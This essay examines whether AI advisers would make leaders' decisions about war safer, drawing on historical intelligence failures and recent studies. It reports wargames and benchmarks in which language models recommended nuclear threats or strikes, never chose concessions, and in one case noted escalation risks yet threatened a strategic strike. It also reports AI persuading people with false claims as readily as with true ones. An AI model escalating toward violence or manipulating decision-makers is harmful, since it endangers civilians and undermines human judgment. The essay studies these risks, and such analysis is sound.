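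Success rates can mislead even about how well leaders serve their own interests. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a 60% chance of winning $10 with a 20% chance of winning $100. The second bet is worth $20 on average and the first $6, but someone who always takes the second will fail four times out of five. A government that rarely fails may be avoiding long shots, including some that would have been worth taking. If the long shots are wars, avoiding them could make the government safer even if it achieves less.

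When Anwar Sadat attacked Israel in October 1973, he put his chance of success at no more than about 30%, by one account. His war minister had thought the idea so poor that he refused to plan for it, and Sadat dismissed him. Sadat also hid the early planning from his National Defence Council because he knew its members would object. His decision would score poorly in a study of procedure, but the war did lead to the talks he wanted and eventually to the return of the Sinai peninsula. It also killed thousands of people and caused a nuclear alert in the United States. The peace treaty that followed in 1979 has lasted, so even a measure of the decision's safety would depend on how many years it covered.

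Jost's earlier doctoral dissertation, *Decision by Design* (2018), comes closer to measuring safety. It uses data on 857 decision-making and coordinating bodies, such as national security councils, from 1946 to 2012, and finds that countries with stronger bodies were less likely to get into crises with other states. Jost argues that a government whose parts share information also sends clearer signals to its rivals, so each side is less likely to misjudge the other. This supports the hope that better-informed leaders avoid crises and don't just pick the ones they can win.

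But leaders choose these councils, just as they choose whether to listen in the example of the 100 crises. According to Jost's theory, the leaders who set up strong councils are those who feel safe from their officials. Such leaders may also have less need of a foreign quarrel to stay in power, in which case they would have fewer crises even if they learned nothing from the councils. The satellite study has a similar weakness. Councils that a leader did not choose would give better evidence, for example where a parliament or coalition partner forced one on a prime minister. Researchers could then see whether the prime minister started fewer crises afterwards, and whether those crises were less dangerous.

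## What the record implies for AI advisers

Leaders mostly choose their own councils, and will probably choose their own AI advisers too. An AI adviser might still remove some of the causes of past failures. The table lists eight of these causes, with a rough judgment of whether an AI adviser would remove each one.

| Cause of failure | Example | Likely effect of an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered facts | The al-Qaeda members in California before 9/11 | Removes much of it |
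| Overload | The telegrams of late July 1914 | Could reduce it or make it worse |
| Slow analysis | The Shin Bet's warning about three hours before Hamas attacked | Removes most of it |
| Poor calibration | Officials whose "90%" was right 58% of the time | Could reduce it, but unproven for wars |
| Analysts' fear for their careers | The low count of the enemy in Vietnam in 1967 | Removes the fear, but not the pressure for a particular answer |
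| Distrust of the source | Trump and Gabbard before the Iran war | Could reduce it if the AI has a good record |
| Unwelcome conclusions | The warnings about occupying Iraq | Mostly leaves it |
| Dangerous aims | Hitler and Czechoslovakia | Leaves it or makes it worse |

### Scattered facts, overload and delay

An AI system can search far more files than a team of analysts can read. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radar, ships' transmitters and social media. Users can ask it questions in plain English and set conditions that trigger an alert. This description relies largely on Palantir's own claims. Still, a system with access to both CIA and FBI files would have had a good chance of connecting the clues that different offices held in 2001. But an AI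 system can combine only the data that officials give it. Several senior Israeli officers, including the head of the army, never saw Hamas's attack plan, and an intelligence service that doesn't show them such a plan may not give it to an AI either.

The Iran war provides the best evidence on speed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an American air force officer, cites Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as saying that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said intelligence on Iranian threats reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Both commanders had reason to praise equipment their forces were using, but delays like these are easy to measure.

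Saving time makes a decision safer only if the leader uses that time to think. Two days of argument, rather than faster analysis, led Kennedy to give up the idea of bombing Cuba. An AI could have summarized the telegrams of July 1914 overnight, but someone would still have had to decide what to leave out of the summary. In November 1964, Johnson's advisers left their own intelligence panel's doubts about bombing North Vietnam out of their report to him.

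### Calibration and consistency

Developers can score an AI on thousands of forecasts, which American agencies have resisted doing with their analysts. If an AI rates 1,000 events 80% likely and 800 of them happen, its true success rate on such questions is probably within 2.5 points of 80%. With only 20 forecasts, the margin would be about 18 points. But most of the 1,000 questions would have to be about ordinary subjects such as elections or economic growth. The AI's score on them might reveal little about how well it can judge rare situations, such as whether a regime will survive the killing of its leader.

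An AI may also give different answers when asked the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 imagined nuclear-policy problems, varying the country and the wording and asking each model every version five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended a nuclear option, mostly a threat. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others.

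The study did not test human experts, who might also contradict themselves. But a president can easily ask an AI the same question five times, which would be awkward with a national security adviser. If a model recommends attacking in 20% of its answers, a leader who asks five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting that recommendation at least once.

### Fear for careers

An AI has no career to protect, but it follows instructions written by people who do. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small language model play eight countries in a wargame lasting 14 simulated days. They ran the game ten times with each set of instructions and scored how far the countries escalated. Telling the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking it to balance its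 objectives against the risks cut the score by 28%. A short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%, so asking the model to think about the danger worked much better than giving it information.

The changes that made models more cautious each added fewer than 50 words, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a cautious adviser. But other words could presumably make a model less cautious. In 1967 Westmoreland's headquarters had to pressure its own officers and the CIA to keep the count of the enemy low. With an AI, one official could slant the advice by adding a paragraph to its instructions. Investigators might at least find that paragraph later, which is harder with a hint dropped at a meeting.

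### Distrust, unwelcome news and dangerous aims

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how readily future officers rely on an AI. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

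Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That would be a serious problem, but the figure seems to include people who kept a first answer that was already right. The cadets had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total, and the analysis covers 516, far too many if it counted only rounds where their first answer differed from the AI's.

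The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, and whether the adviser was a machine made almost no difference. A good track record could therefore earn an AI some trust. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that decision-makers also wanted to know why an AI recommended something, and treated it as "just another voice in the process," comparing its view with those of the human experts present.

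Leaders often want a particular answer, but nobody in the aircraft test did. A president can dismiss an AI's forecast as easily as Trump dismissed his agencies' judgment of Iran in 2025. With no ambitious official to blame, he could blame the company that built the AI.

Good advice helps least when a leader's aims are dangerous. A leader who is almost confident enough to attack may do so once a better forecast raises his estimate of success, and an AI may reason the same way. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked the model GPT-4o-mini 64,000 times how strongly it favoured an invasion, on a scale from 0 to 100, in scenarios resembling recent wars. Raising the chance of a quick victory from at most 30% to at least 70% added about 23 points, and high public support added about 26. Each kind of harm lowered the score by 10 points or less, and civilian deaths in the invaded country lowered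 it least. The model is old, and one of the others he tried was less willing to invade when victory was likely, so today's models may weigh these factors differently.

### Why an AI might do better than officials

A leader can ask an AI adviser questions at any hour, including ones he would be embarrassed to ask a general. In the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara took two days to point out that an air strike would kill Soviet citizens as well as Cubans. An AI asked to list everyone near the missiles would probably have included the Soviets immediately.

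Jost argues that leaders often put up with poor information because well-informed officials could threaten them. An AI cannot run for office or lead a coup, so it might give an insecure ruler good advice without that risk. But officials can also restrain a leader by objecting, resigning or refusing orders. A leader who replaces them with a machine that always obeys will be better informed, but fewer people will be able to stop him. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) adds that people who accept a computer's output without question become less likely to use and maintain their own expertise.

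AI may also be better than people at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had researched the issues and could earn bonuses. Among people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the fourth, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

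The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

### Why a head of government may be harder to persuade

The people in these experiments had little at stake. A president has usually heard the main arguments already, has advisers on the other side and may suffer politically if he changes his mind. Even in the experiments, the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The researchers paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A president can stop reading, and Bush did not finish the Iraq estimate. The human persuaders were also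 strangers, while a leader may have known his closest advisers for decades.

The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later. The fading matters less if the leader decides the same day, and an AI could repeat its argument every day.

A bigger problem is that an AI can be persuasive without being right. False claims seemed to persuade participants about as well as true ones, and the participants mostly could not tell which were which. A defence minister who wants a war could use the same AI to prepare his case. And if an AI can talk a leader out of something he firmly wants, it is no longer just informing him and then obeying, and safety depends on its judgment of what he ought to want.

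### Why the record may be too hopeful a guide

Leaders still choose what to ask AI advisers. The Washington Institute describes how American forces in Iran used Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude as an added reasoning layer, to help find and rank targets. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, though planners had probably chosen many of the first 1,000 before the war.

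O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that these AI systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war went on. World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* similarly distinguishes targeting, which has received most of the attention, from strategic decisions. None of these accounts describes Trump asking an AI whether to attack at all.

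Speed did not prevent a mistake on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so it is unclear how much AI contributed. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia.

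Rivals will have AI advisers too. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target American naval forces. If both sides' advisers gave the same estimate of who would win a war, the two governments could more easily reach the kind of bargain Fearon describes. But each AI would work partly from its own side's secrets and could help that side bluff. The Carnegie Endowment also expects that leaders may lose time wondering whether AI has shaped their adversary's actions.

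Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The models also described dangers without acting on them. On one turn, for example, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of further escalation, yet threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

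An adviser that never recommends a concession would have been little use to Kennedy on 27 October 1962, when he secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. But Payne's models were playing to win, not advising anyone, and his games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. In Jensen and colleagues' study, one model recommended no escalation in 58% of its crisis answers. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players and acknowledge in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they do not know what causes AI players to escalate.

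### An adviser that questions the decision

In April 2026, Forethought proposed that when the stakes are high, an AI should question how a person is making a decision. The author spent only a couple of days on the proposal and calls its conclusions very tentative. He wrote the answers he would want in four scenarios and compared them with those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the highest-stakes scenarios, the models mostly went straight into detailed analysis.

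In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development. The safety team cannot rule out that its latest model is deceptive, but rivals seem to be continuing their work. In the proposed answer, the adviser suggests intermediate options such as a 90-day pause, points out that the rumours about rivals may be wrong, and recommends involving the board and outside auditors. The adviser also asks what evidence would make the company stop, and suggests that the company publish its answer.

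The historical record gives this approach some support. Israeli investigators found no discussion of "what if we're wrong?" before October 2023, and an AI could have raised the question every week. The most useful part may be asking a leader, before he sees the estimate, to write down the lowest chance of success he would accept, because he will then find it harder to lower that figure.

The draft's main weakness is a rule that the AI should not challenge the user's framing if it expects this to frustrate him. That is sensible for career advice, but leaders who badly need to be challenged will often resent it. Johnson shut Humphrey out of his discussions after one written warning. The draft partly allows for this by giving the AI more reason to speak up when more is at stake, and by having it consider whether the user would be grateful in hindsight. For decisions about war, the AI should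 probably raise its doubts once in every case, so that no leader could take them as personal criticism. The doubts would have to be specific to the crisis, or leaders might soon treat them as routine, as Betts observed of devil's advocates.

A leader can also answer every question carefully and still attack. In another scenario, an executive dismisses the AI's concerns about safety research and asks for help justifying a minimal share of computing power for that research. The AI states its disagreement and then helps. The proposal would do little about a leader with dangerous aims unless the separate rules against causing harm applied.

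The note also compares only what the models wrote, not what people did after reading it. Researchers could test the idea by putting officials in a simulated crisis, giving half of them an AI that questions their decisions and half an AI that only answers what they ask, and counting how many in each group choose to attack.
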